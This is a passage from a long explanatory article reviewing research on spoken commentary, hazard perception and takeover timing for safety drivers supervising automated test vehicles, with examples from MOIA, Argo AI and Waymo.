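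Commentary also lets other people hear when the driver's attention lapses. A driver who looks at a phone for 26.5 seconds can describe the road only by guessing. A co-driver would hear either a long silence or commentary that didn't match the street, and could speak up before anything went wrong.

This account of how commentary works is mostly inference. The trainers at MOIA claim that commentary makes perception conscious, which supports what the account says about search and perhaps about prediction. They do not claim that it counters overtrust or that a colleague should listen for gaps in the commentary.

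The main objection to commentary is that it could tire the driver further. If overload causes the vigilance decrement, constant searching and talking might bring it on sooner. The experiment with 60 drivers supports that worry, though it gave them more to look at rather than something to say. They also had to judge a new car every two to four seconds, which is closer to driving on a busy high street than on an empty road at night. My guess is therefore that commentary might help when little is happening but interfere when a lot is.

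Practice could also weaken commentary's effect on attention. A driver who has passed the same bus stop many times can say "bus stop, watch for people crossing" without looking. Even an accurate commentary doesn't guarantee that the driver will act, because a driver can describe a cyclist correctly and still expect the car to respond.

A co-driver may also not know whether a pause in the commentary means distraction or concentration, because good drivers stop talking when the traffic demands all their attention. If the driver is alone, nobody hears the pause. Uber already had video showing where its driver was looking, and a recorded commentary would have been no more useful than that video if nobody played it back.

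### Why a chat is not a commentary

If commentary worked only by keeping drivers awake, an ordinary conversation or a quiz might work just as well. To find out, researchers would have to measure separately whether talking makes drivers more alert, helps them detect hazards sooner, or improves how they handle the car after taking over, because a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the others.

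Azimi and colleagues compared conversation with silence in a driving simulator. Their 38 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself until a recorded voice asked them to take control. Before the request, they had a natural conversation, did a demanding memory exercise by ear, or had no extra task. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped or a stationary vehicle blocking a lane.

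Hazard type had the most influence on what drivers did. They took longer and drove less consistently when the hazard was a pedestrian. The conversation and the memory exercise had smaller effects on their control of the car. Signs of the drivers' internal state, such as skin conductance, heart rhythm and brain activity, varied more with the task.

This result is about how drivers respond to a hazard, not how they detect it. The recorded voice told drivers when to act, so they did not have to discover the problem themselves, whereas a safety driver may get no such warning. The researchers also measured each manoeuvre from the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals, which excludes the time taken to notice the hazard and decide what to do.

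The experiment was also a weak test of whether conversation relieves monotony. The car stopped after every takeover so that participants could fill in a questionnaire, and those breaks may have kept them alert whether or not they talked. Conversation might help a driver more in the third hour of an uneventful shift. Even then, researchers would need to show that the driver noticed hazards sooner rather than just feeling more awake.

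Speaking aloud does not in itself direct attention to the road. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues had 14 people do various tasks in a real car while it drove itself on a closed track. In one task, a phone displayed the name of a colour in letters of a different colour, and participants said the colour of the letters. At 30 km/h they looked up from the phone about once every four seconds. In another, they felt for screws in a bag of chocolate balls and switched their gaze to the road only about once every 20 seconds.

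The type of task affected how quickly people responded to a takeover request. Each request came 30 seconds after the automation started, so the experiment could not show whether any task prevented a decline in vigilance over a longer drive. The participants naming colours spoke continuously, but everything they needed for the task was on the phone.

A conversation can also continue without either person paying attention to the road, even when both are looking ahead. Two colleagues discussing last night's football can keep talking while a cyclist moves out in front of them. In a commentary, the driver's next sentence should be about the cyclist, so a co-driver can notice if the driver doesn't mention it.

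## What experiments on spoken commentary have found

Researchers have tested whether people drive better after practising commentary and, separately, whether talking helps or hinders their driving at the time. A course that uses commentary only as an exercise is useful if the benefit lasts after drivers stop talking. The case for live commentary in a test car also depends on how much speaking interferes with driving.

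Most of the studies use a hazard perception test. Participants watch film shot from the driver's position and press a key or click a mouse when they see something that would make them brake or steer. The researchers then compare how many hazards people found and how quickly they responded.

### Driving after commentary training

In 2010, David Crundall and three other researchers tested commentary training on learner drivers in a simulator. Young and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for the method. Every learner first drove a virtual route with nine hazards. One group then learned commentary driving, and the researchers compared its later driving with that of a control group. The trained learners had fewer crashes, and they slowed down and braked sooner as they approached hazards. The untrained learners drove as if the hazards had surprised them. Training helped more with some types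 of hazard than others.

Simulated crashes and braking are closer than key presses to what matters on the road, but learners have plenty of room to improve. Commentary courses also usually combine an expert's example with practice at speaking, so the result supports the training as a whole but doesn't show how much the speaking contributed.

In *Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers* (2009), Isler, Starkey and Williamson had people practise commentary without hearing an expert first. They recruited 24 drivers aged 18 or 19, and eight older drivers who had held a full licence for 15.5 years on average. Their test was harder than usual because participants had to search for hazards ahead and in three mirrors while doing a task that stood in for steering, using the mouse to keep a square around a moving dot.

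After the first test, eight of the young drivers and all eight experienced drivers watched 12 traffic videos and commented aloud on the hazards. Of the other 16 young drivers, half watched the same videos in silence and half watched muted television adverts. Everyone then took a second test with new clips. The two untrained groups did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

| Group | Hazards found before | Hazards found after |
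|---|---|---|
| Young drivers, trained (8) | 73.1% | 77.2% |
| Young drivers, untrained (16) | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| Experienced drivers, trained (8) | 87.5% | 75.0% |

In the second test, the trained young drivers found about three more of the 23 hazards than the untrained ones, mostly because the untrained group's score had fallen since the first test. The researchers concluded that the second set of clips was harder and that training had kept the trained drivers' scores up.

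The experienced drivers' scores are less encouraging for safety driver training. Although these drivers also practised commentary, their score fell by 12.5 points, almost as much as that of the untrained young drivers. Isler and colleagues assumed that training could not have harmed them and attributed the drop to the harder clips. That is reasonable, but there is also no sign in these figures that training helped them. The experiment did not include a group of untrained experienced drivers, which would have settled the question.

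The young drivers may have learned what to prioritize rather than how to see hazards. Losing the dot set off a warning sound, but missing a hazard had no consequence, so they had a reason to concentrate on the dot. During the commentary exercise, with no dot to follow, they mentioned about as many hazards as the experienced drivers. After training, they found more hazards than the untrained group without making more errors with the dot.

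The scoring may also be flawed. A click counted only if the participant then named the hazard correctly, and the trained group had just practised naming hazards aloud in 12 videos. Some of its advantage could therefore have been in describing hazards rather than noticing them. The evidence on speed is weaker still, because the paper gives two different averages for the trained young drivers in the second test, 6.83 and 7.66 seconds. If 6.83 is correct, they were faster than the untrained group, which averaged 7.65 seconds. The 7.66 figure is so close to the untrained group's average that it may be a copying error.

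In 2013, Wetton and two other researchers compared different kinds of video training for novice drivers. Some novices listened to an expert commentary, while others listened to it and also silently made up their own. The extra exercise brought no benefit beyond that of listening, but Young and colleagues point out that nobody could check whether participants had produced a silent commentary. The experiment also included exercises in predicting what would happen next, which helped in an immediate test, though less than the expert commentary did.

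The largest gain in seconds comes from training for older drivers. Wood, Black and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Perception in Older Drivers With Eye Disease*, cite a programme after which older drivers responded to hazards 0.81 seconds sooner than before. That would be a substantial gain, since in their own study drivers with eye disease responded 0.73 seconds later than drivers of similar age without it.

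The figure doesn't isolate the effect of speaking, because drivers in the programme commented on traffic clips themselves and then heard an expert comment on the same clips. It also compares the drivers with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice, and only a control group could show how much. Wood and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether faster responses in such tests make people safer on real roads.

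Other studies support this finding but don't isolate the effect of commentary. *The effects of road commentary training on novice drivers' visual search behaviour*, a preliminary eye-tracking study, reports that novices identified a larger share of hazards after training. Isler and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment that combined commentary with lessons on anticipating hazards and searching the scene. The training changed where young drivers looked, both on the road and in the laboratory, and some of the laboratory changes were still measurable three to six months later. This is the best sign in these studies that habits can outlast a course, but the result can't be attributed to commentary alone.

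### A control group that was also looking for hazards

In many of these experiments, the control group watched the same traffic film with the sound off and had nothing to do. They may have stopped paying attention or expected to learn nothing. If they then did worse than people who heard a commentary, it may be because the commentary kept listeners interested.

Young and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by having all 46 participants, whose average age was 20, press a key whenever they saw a hazard in a 30-minute driving video. About half heard an experienced commentary driver describe the scene, while the rest watched without sound. All then took three hazard perception tests, each with about seven minutes of film and ten hazards. Within each group, half gave a running commentary during the first two tests and half stayed silent, and everyone was silent in the third.

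Among the participants who never spoke, those who had heard the expert found more hazards in the first test. This advantage had disappeared by the second test, and they were no faster than the others in any of the three tests. In the final silent test, participants who had practised giving a commentary did no better than those who had kept quiet.

The researchers concluded that the benefit comes from actively observing the road, whether people search for hazards in silence or listen to someone describe them. If so, the earlier studies found a real benefit, but a simpler exercise might also provide it, such as having trainees watch the same film and press a key at every hazard.

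The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from commentary. It had an 83% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which statisticians regard as large, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Expecting a large difference was not unreasonable, since Isler's trained and untrained groups had differed by more than one standard deviation, and another study, with ten people in each group, had reported a difference of 1.54. But small groups often produce exaggerated estimates, so the true benefit could be much smaller and still be useful.

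Everyone in the 2017 experiment had held a licence for at least a year, and the researchers accept that learners might gain more from commentary. The effect on professionals is harder to predict. Young and colleagues cite earlier work in which video-based commentary training improved the scores of experienced police drivers, but they also say that such studies typically used passive control groups.

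### Responding while speaking

Earlier studies that found a benefit from commentary tested people after they had finished speaking, although advanced drivers usually learn it by speaking while they drive. Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014), in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses*, tested people while they spoke. In the first of two experiments, participants who gave a live commentary on the test clips took longer to respond to hazards than an untrained group who watched in silence.

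The second experiment added a shorter, clipped commentary, which the researchers hoped would be less demanding. Participants who gave either kind of commentary found fewer hazards and responded later than silent participants. The clipped version was no better than the full one, although instructors recommend short phrases.

These experiments left the cause uncertain. In the first, the group that spoke had listened to an example commentary and the silent group had not, so the groups differed in training as well as in speech. Young and colleagues designed the 2017 experiment to separate the effects of training and speech. The table shows how the four groups did in the first two tests.

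| | Stayed silent | Gave a commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the expert | Found more hazards than the other silent group, in the first test only | Found fewer hazards than the other speakers and responded later |
| Watched without sound | Standard for comparison | No measurable cost |

Participants who had heard the expert took about 400 milliseconds longer to respond when they had to give a commentary. Speaking did not slow the others, who had received only brief instructions to say what they could see, what might happen and what they would do. Talking about the road therefore does not always slow responses, and something about producing a commentary like the expert's seems to have caused the delay.

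The researchers suggest that the reason could be the effort of speaking without pauses or the effort of predicting what other road users will do, and they think prediction is more likely. Both groups of speakers changed their eye movements in the same way, which suggests that they spoke roughly the same amount, and the untrained speakers may simply have described what they saw. But the instructions had told those speakers to say what might happen. The researchers did not analyse recordings of what they said, so nobody knows whether they left the predictions out.

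If prediction is the part of commentary that takes the most effort, safety drivers could save effort by leaving it out, but that would remove much of the reason for speaking.

The eye movements give some idea of where the delay arises. In the 2014 experiment, participants who gave a commentary looked at each spot for less time than silent participants did, but their eyes reached the hazard no later. The researchers interpreted the shorter glances as a sign of more active visual search. Experienced drivers also take shorter glances than novices, so the result seemed encouraging.

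The follow-up experiment made that interpretation less likely. All the speakers took shorter glances, whether or not they had been trained, and the difference disappeared when they stopped speaking. Conversation also shortens drivers' glances, so the effort of speaking is probably the cause. Speakers spent as much time looking at the hazards as silent participants did. In the second test, however, they were later to look at them, which the researchers could not easily explain. Overall, the evidence suggests that speakers can look at a hazard in time and still be slow to act on it, a delay that a camera tracking a safety driver's eyes would not detect.

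Real drivers can compensate in ways the participants could not, by slowing down or by not talking when the traffic gets difficult. A safety driver can also stop talking, but cannot slow the car without taking over from the automated driving system. Young and colleagues advise against giving a commentary on the road without expert supervision. They are also concerned about police pursuits, in which an officer alone in the car may have to describe the risks to a control room while driving at high speed. When there are two officers, the guidance is that the passenger should describe the risks.

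### What research on thinking aloud adds

Psychologists have long studied how people think by asking them to talk while they work. This method, called a think-aloud protocol, is useful only if talking doesn't change the thinking much. Monsalve and colleagues, who used it when recording a driver at roundabouts, distinguish three levels of difficulty.

At the easiest level, people say what is already in their minds as words, which takes no extra effort. At the next level, they have to find words for something they hold in mind in another form. For example, a driver who sees an indicator flashing has to put the sight into words, which may make the task take longer. At the hardest level, people have to report information that isn't already in mind, so they must search their memories or examine their own reasons.

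Monsalve and colleagues say that even at the hardest level, speaking adds time but doesn't change the thinking itself. A small delay doesn't matter to a researcher studying how someone solves a puzzle, but in a car it can make a correct decision to brake come too late.

This research also helps to explain why studies of talking drivers disagree. In a 1997 experiment that Young and colleagues describe, Crundall and Underwood asked people to say what they were looking at during a hazard perception test. Speaking changed neither their responses nor their eye movements. But they could pause when they liked and did not have to predict anything. In a full commentary, the speaker has to describe the scene, predict the next few seconds and state a decision before the scene changes.

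Researchers therefore cannot treat thinking aloud and commentary as the same task. A driver who reports whatever comes to mind may perform almost as well as in silence, but the report may contain few predictions. So the 1997 result does not show that a safety driver could give a full live commentary without performing worse.

### Whether practice removes the cost

Supporters of commentary can reply that the participants in these experiments were beginners, and that a driver who has given commentaries for months may barely notice the effort. Police forces and advanced driving instructors have taught the technique for decades, and they probably would not have done so if it always made people slow.

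The second test in the 2017 experiment is the only direct check here of whether unfamiliarity caused the impairment. If it did, the impairment should have begun to shrink after the first seven minutes of speaking, but it did not. Participants who had heard the expert were still slower and less accurate than the other speakers.

Seven minutes is very little practice, however. Changing gear also takes longer than that to learn, and a learner's first seven minutes would not show that it always distracts drivers. The result rules out a very quick recovery, but it does not show what happens after three weeks of training or a year of work. The participants also had to press a key for each hazard while they practised, which may have made commentary harder to learn.

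Practice may not remove the interference completely, because looking for hazards does not seem to become automatic in the way that steering does. In a 1999 experiment cited by Isler and colleagues, saying random letters aloud interfered heavily with hazard perception even in experienced drivers. This suggests that people have no attention to spare even after years of driving, though random letters probably interfere more than commentary does because they have nothing to do with the road.

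The driver in the roundabout recordings, who had 25 years' experience, made several practice trips with the researchers' help. After some journeys he could concentrate on his driving while he talked. The researchers kept his trips to between 10 and 15 minutes to avoid prolonged stress. They did not time his reactions, so it is unclear whether talking still slowed them.

To settle this, researchers would need to test people at intervals throughout a full course, both speaking and silent. If speaking no longer slowed them after a few weeks, live commentary would look much safer. If it still slowed them but they felt more at ease, it would look worse, because they would no longer notice the delay.

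### Driving assessors in a simulated automated car

The study closest to a safety driver's work took place on Dutch roads in November 2024. For *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues recruited ten professional driving assessors from the CBR, the Dutch driver-licensing body. These assessors train new driving examiners. The researchers analysed data from eight of them because the sound recordings of the other two had failed.

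In what researchers call a Wizard of Oz study, the assessors supervised a car that only appeared to drive itself. Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and pedals, behind a partition that hid a professional driver in front. The driver imitated an automated lane-keeping system, which steers and controls speed in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A screen showed the assessor a live view through the windscreen, and two smaller screens replaced the side mirrors. The assessor pressed two buttons on the wheel to take control.

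The assessors talked about what they saw, thought and decided, with reminders from an experimenter beside them. The main part of each drive lasted 73 minutes on average. In total, the system issued 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over, and the assessors took control another 43 times without a request.

The assessors' remarks show what skilled supervision can involve. They kept checking the mirrors and neighbouring lanes so they would know how much room they had if they needed to take over. They looked for the cause of each request and were unsettled when they couldn't find one. They also intervened early, for example when the car left such a large gap in front that other drivers might cut in. Several of these habits match the anticipation that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants from safety drivers.

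Assessors usually responded to takeover requests by pressing the buttons at once, and worked out what was happening during or after the takeover. One agreed that his response had been a startle reaction. He had been thinking aloud on and off throughout the drive, but this evidently hadn't prepared him for the request.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that the assessors supervised the car far more actively than a Level 3 system requires. Such a system lets people look away until it signals them to take over. The instructions may account for part of this extra supervision, because they made monitoring the system the assessors' main task. Thinking aloud may also have contributed, since the researchers acknowledge that it could have made the assessors more analytical than usual.

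No group of assessors did the same drive in silence, so the study cannot show whether talking affected their safety. The researchers did not count missed hazards, and they could not judge how well assessors regained control because the hidden driver was steering throughout. The 43 voluntary takeovers cannot replace these measures, because their number depended partly on which of the four experimenters ran the session and how that person created difficult situations.

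The researchers used a language model to identify the main themes in the transcripts and select quotations. Two other models produced broadly similar themes, so the result does not depend on one model's choices. But the analysis is limited to what the assessors talked about. If an assessor watched a mirror without mentioning it, the transcript would not show it.

### From these participants to a test shift

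None of these experiments tested working safety drivers or measured whether commentary helps anyone catch the failures of a real automated driving system. The participants were mostly students, learners, novices and older motorists. Safety drivers have passed a selection process and know the car's weaknesses, so they may find commentary easier than a student does but also gain less from it.

The tasks differ even more. The 2017 tests lasted about seven minutes each and contained a hazard about every 40 seconds, while a safety driver may spend hours watching a car deal correctly with every cyclist and parked van. In those conditions, commentary might keep the driver attentive enough to justify an extra 400 milliseconds, or it might tire the driver so much that the delay grows as the shift goes on. We can't tell which from these experiments, because none of them had people give commentary for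 several hours.

People taking a hazard perception test also know what they are supposed to respond to. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb, they press the key. A safety driver who sees the same pedestrian has to decide whether the car will stop by itself, and may be right to do nothing. Someone who became better at spotting hazards could therefore still be poor at judging when to intervene.

A direct trial would have to compare trained safety drivers who speak with equally trained ones who stay silent, both early and late in a shift. This would be hard to do on public roads because dangerous failures are rare. If a car failed dangerously once every 50 hours, 1,000 hours of driving would produce about 20 failures, split between the two groups. Researchers could stage failures more often in a simulator or on a closed track, but drivers would soon expect them, and commentary is supposed to help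 during long stretches when nothing happens.

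## From naming a hazard to taking control

After naming a hazard, such as "van in our lane", a safety driver still has to predict what the car will do, see that it is leaving too little room, decide to intervene, move hands and feet, control the car and check that the automation is off. Commentary could shorten the steps up to the decision, but it does little to shorten the later ones.

### The takeover, step by step

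If a van has stopped in the lane ahead of a test car, the driver first has to notice it. Commentary could help the driver notice it sooner by keeping them searching for things to name, but experiments have had mixed results on whether commentary training makes people respond sooner.

The driver then predicts how the car will behave, and a confident prediction can delay the response. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, had 49 drivers follow a van at 100 km/h in a simulator. On the first drive they used plain cruise control, which holds a set speed and never brakes for traffic. On the second they used adaptive cruise control, which failed without warning on two of the six occasions when the van braked. Drivers braked later in these failures than they had with plain cruise control, when they knew they had to brake themselves.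 They responded faster to the second failure than to the first, probably because they no longer assumed the system would work.

The researchers asked the drivers what had first alerted them. Twenty-seven said the system had not handled the situation as they expected, and 12 said the van had come too close. Nine had not noticed a failure.

There are two plausible reasons for the delay. Drivers may compare how quickly the van grows in their view with how quickly it would grow if the system were braking, and respond only once the difference has built up. Or supervising may make them less alert, so they take longer to respond to the same evidence. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues built a mathematical model of each explanation, and both models predicted the average braking times fairly well. If the first explanation is right, a driver who says "car should slow by the lamp post" has a definite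 expectation to check the car against. Commentary would help only by keeping the driver alert if the second is right.

Next, the driver has to judge whether the margin is shrinking too fast. Researchers often measure the margin as time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. Drivers can't calculate that at the wheel, but they can see when the car has reached a landmark, such as a lamp post, without slowing. Commentary that names the landmark beforehand could save the most time at this step, provided the driver acts on it.

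Commentary can prepare a driver to take control only if there is something to see. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, separates predictable failures, which come with external cues, from unpredictable ones. Commentary can help with a van ahead, but not with a steering fault on an empty road. It also cannot shorten the movement to the pedal, which depends on where the foot already is.

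Commentary may make it harder to control the car well. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator, each following a warning seven seconds before a potential collision. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their first, reflexive movements. But the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning the driver's ability minus the demands of the task. A driver giving a commentary might know more about the scene but have less capacity left to deal with it, which is a good reason to stop talking once the takeover begins.

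The last step is to confirm that the automation is off. A driver who mistakes the mode may let go of the wheel when the automation is off, leaving nobody driving, or be surprised when the automation turns the wheel. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants trainees to recognise which mode the car is in so that they always know who is responsible for driving.

Turning the automation off does not necessarily stop the car. The University of Illinois warns its test crews that the emergency button disengages the computer but that the safety driver may still have to brake. Argo AI's cars had a yellow button that switched off self-driving and left the car rolling, and a red one that also shut down the powertrain. A driver could finish the takeover by saying "manual" to tell the co-driver who was in control, but would still have to check that they had control before saying it.

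### Takeover times without a warning

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count an input as conscious when the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

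An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases that four vehicle manufacturers reported, the average was 1.14 seconds, with each manufacturer's average between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The manufacturers' data come from real cars, so they may be the better guide to road tests. But the situations differed between the two sets, so the shorter average does not show that those drivers were more skilful. In both sets, most takeovers are fairly quick and a few take far longer. The average hides these slow takeovers, which matter most for safety.

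These figures have a more basic problem for safety drivers, because they measure time from the car's request for help. A safety driver often has to act without a request, so there is no obvious point at which to start timing. Researchers could start when the hazard became visible or when the car should have begun to brake, and would get very different times for the same takeover.

A warning also replaces much of the driver's noticing, predicting and deciding, because it shows that something is wrong and that the driver must act now. Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* and found that alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times. Taken at face value, that means a driver without an alert needs almost three times as long.

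In some experiments, the automation switched off without warning. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes one in which 75% of participants then could not keep the car in its lane. In another, even people who were watching the road drifted out of their lane. Watching the road is therefore not enough, although a safety driver who keeps their hands near the wheel and habitually expects failure should do better than these participants.

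Recordings of ordinary drivers using driver assistance come closer to the safety driver's position, because many of these drivers take over without a request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 such takeovers. Drivers who braked or steered usually began before the assistance disengaged, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

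The danger often grew after the assistance disengaged. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead at disengagement, and in 78.5% of them the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. Even after the driver starts braking, the gap keeps closing until the car has lost enough speed.

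### Two drivers at 50 km/h

Suppose the test car is travelling towards the stationary van at a steady 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second. If it started braking at a lamp post 40 metres before the van, it could stop in time at a moderate 2.4 metres per second squared (m/s²), so a driver could reasonably expect it to be slowing by that point. But the software has missed the van and never brakes.

The road is straight, level and dry, and the driver brakes without steering. The car immediately decelerates at a constant 5 m/s², which is slightly generous because real brakes take a moment to build up force. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 13.9² ÷ (2 × 5) = 19.3 metres.

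The first driver has already named the van and said that they will brake if the car is not slowing at the lamp post. From there, they take one second to see that it isn't slowing and brake. The second driver first notices the van when the car fails to slow at the lamp post, and takes 2.5 seconds to understand the problem, decide and brake. Both times are assumptions. For comparison, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues list five simulator studies of manual driving in which a vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly, and the average time to brake ranged from 1.04 to 3.32 seconds.

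The table adds two variations on the first driver. One reacts 0.4 seconds later because of the effort of speaking, a delay that Young and colleagues measured in some people giving a commentary. The other waits a second longer in case the car brakes late.

| Driver | Time from lamp post to braking | Distance before braking | Total distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has named the van and chosen when to brake | 1.0 s | 13.9 m | 33.2 m | Stops 6.8 m short of the van |
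| The same, but slower because of speaking | 1.4 s | 19.4 m | 38.7 m | Stops 1.3 m short |
| Has named the van but waits another second | 2.0 s | 27.8 m | 47.1 m | Hits the van at 30 km/h |
| First notices the van when the car fails to slow | 2.5 s | 34.7 m | 54.0 m | Hits the van at 43 km/h |

In the 1.5 seconds between the first driver and the last, the car travels 20.8 metres, which is more than the whole braking distance. A driver can easily lose that advantage by hesitating. The third driver sees the van, names it and predicts what the car should do, but hesitates and hits the van.

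The example supports preparation more than it supports speaking aloud. A driver who silently noticed the van and chose the lamp post would do as well as the first driver, without risking the 0.4-second delay. Commentary is worth that risk only for drivers who would otherwise have missed the van or put off the decision.

Waiting until the lamp post also leaves little room for softer braking. When drivers in Wang and Zhou's recordings took over while closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, their median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% of the peaks exceeded 5 m/s². Braking at a constant 3.3 m/s², even the first driver would hit the van at about 16 km/h.

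If the driver chose a point 20 metres earlier, the same one-second response would leave enough room to stop with a deceleration of about 2.1 m/s². But a car that had detected the van might not have started braking by then, so the driver would sometimes take over from software that was about to brake.

### Argo AI's policy of taking over early

Argo AI accepted those needless takeovers. Deadline Detroit quotes the company's view that "there is no upside" to letting a doubtful situation play out on a real road. Argo's test specialists held their hands close to the wheel, which shortened the physical part of a takeover. They could regain control by gripping the wheel or tapping either pedal.

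Argo's president, Peter Rander, called this a "no heroes" policy in Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles*. He wanted the car to gain experience, but warned that bad things would happen if specialists let it get too close. Without such a rule, a skilled driver might treat a late takeover as proof of competence. In the example above, the driver who waits an extra second may be the one most confident in their braking.

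Argo called a disengagement voluntary if the specialist chose to take control and involuntary if the specialist had to. Neither label showed whether the software had been about to fail, because company policy also required takeovers in some situations, such as school zones, that the software might have handled well.

Argo's engineers used simulation to find that out, continuing the scene from the point where the specialist had stepped in. Waymo (2022) describes a similar method, in which engineers rebuild a hazardous situation from the road and can change the positions or speeds of other road users to make it more demanding. The result depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave. Once a safety driver has braked, the recording shows how a cyclist responded to a braking car, so engineers have to estimate what the cyclist would have done if the car had kept going.

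### The cost of a needless takeover

When a safety driver takes over early, the engineers don't see how the software would have handled the van. If it would have handled the van well, they may also spend time investigating a fault that didn't exist.

How much this matters depends on how well simulation can fill the gap. In *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (Urmson, 2020), Chris Urmson of the self-driving developer Aurora argues that one virtual mile can be orders of magnitude more useful than a mile on the road. If so, losing the end of a road scene matters little. Urmson was defending Aurora's choice to drive fewer miles, but his argument is strong for common situations that engineers can model well. It is weaker for strange ones, which are a large part of the reason for testing on roads.

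Aurora's vehicles had 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 autonomous miles in California that year. Urmson calls it misguided to judge companies by such rates. Doing so could also be dangerous, because a crew whose employer wanted a low rate would have a reason to delay taking control.

A takeover can also cause a crash. In October 2018 a Waymo test car was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle of three lanes in Mountain View, California. A car on its left began moving into its lane to get round a lorry. According to Waymo's collision report (2018), the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to move into the right-hand lane. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The two vehicles collided, and the motorcyclist reported injuries.

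The driver had not seen the motorcycle. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reports that the company's software was tracking both vehicles and that, in simulation, it avoided a collision by slowing down and shifting slightly within its own lane. Waymo was testing its own product after an embarrassing crash, so the result deserves some caution. Still, the account shows how a correct observation can lead to a bad takeover. A driver could have accurately said "car coming in from the left" and still steered into the motorcycle, because the remark doesn't cover the lane on the right.

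One crash cannot show whether early takeovers do more harm than good, because nobody can count the collisions that early takeovers prevented. Sekadakis and Yannis found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher braking and steering and with moderately more crashes. Haste may partly explain this, but drivers also take over faster in dangerous situations, so the association does not prove that faster takeovers cause crashes.

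Taking over early is different from taking over quickly. A driver who acts well before the lamp post has time to check the mirrors and can usually brake gently without leaving the lane. The Waymo driver was trying to be cautious but intervened suddenly. It would be sensible to accept many early takeovers while still teaching drivers to prefer slowing in their own lane to swerving, unless they know the next lane is clear.

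### Rehearsing failures on a closed track

Safety drivers seldom have to make an emergency takeover on the road, so they get little practice there. Instructors provide that practice through fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a system error on a closed track and the trainee has to recover.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium puts other exercises first. Trainees ride through staged scenes in which people perform scripted actions and the instructors know how the car will respond. This teaches trainees the car's normal behaviour, which they need to know before they can recognise a departure from it. Instructors then introduce situations that the system cannot handle, or run it in a degraded state, so that the trainee has to take control.

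Trainees practise different parts of the sequence depending on the fault. Rander told Axios that someone with a computer in the car could make the steering wheel turn hard left. Nothing outside the car warns of such a fault, so the trainee practises reacting with the hands, recovering and checking that automation is off. If the car fails to brake for a dummy at the roadside, the trainee has to go through every step, starting with noticing the dummy. Commentary could help only in the second exercise. Argo AI (2021) said that its fault injection created unexpected scenarios on a test track, but did not mention commentary.

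Trainees on a track know that something will go wrong. The drivers in the cruise control experiment reacted faster after one failure, so a trainee who responds quickly in a fault injection session would probably respond more slowly after a week of uneventful driving. Instructors could reduce this problem by mixing faults into many normal runs. The consortium also allows driving simulators for faults that could injure someone or badly damage a car, though simulators cannot fully reproduce the feel of a real car.

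The consortium says that nobody should ever run fault-injection evaluations on public roads. These tests deliberately make a car unsafe and rely on a trainee who has not yet shown that they can regain control. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 13.9 metres for every second the trainee hesitates. On a public road, it could hit a cyclist who never agreed to take part, instead of the dummy it might hit on a track.

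## How safety drivers are trained over several weeks

Closed-track exercises are only part of a safety driver's course. Companies usually screen applicants, then teach them about the car and its software, and finally let them supervise it in public traffic. MOIA is the most useful current example because it publicly says that it teaches commentary driving. Its trainers have described the course, and MOIA's *When the Car Drives Itself* (2025) includes an interview with Nicholas, a safety driver in Hamburg. He had driven for the company since 2019 and had retrained about two years before the interview. By then MOIA had trained 30 safety drivers.

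### Selecting the trainees

Applicants to MOIA first drive an autonomous vehicle simulator, where they must make decisions and react quickly in complex traffic. They then have an interview with practical cases and visit the depot, where they can ask working safety drivers about the job. MOIA's trainers also list a driving test. They judge applicants' attention, decision-making and willingness to adapt as well as their driving ability.

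A simulator session can show how quickly an applicant reacts to an event, but it is a poor test of how well they would cope with hours of uneventful driving. The depot visit may help, because applicants who would hate the long quiet stretches can find out about them before they start.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends that applicants have at least three years' driving experience and no serious traffic offence in the past three years, and that employers check their criminal records and test them for drugs. It also recommends using interviews and questionnaires to find people who like new technology but are not naively confident in it. Argo AI tested applicants for alcohol and for twice as many types of drug as the consortium's minimum, and checked their education and employment history. Argo AI's *AVS Test Specialist*, an advert for jobs starting in early 2021, also asked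 for people who could type well on a laptop in a moving car.

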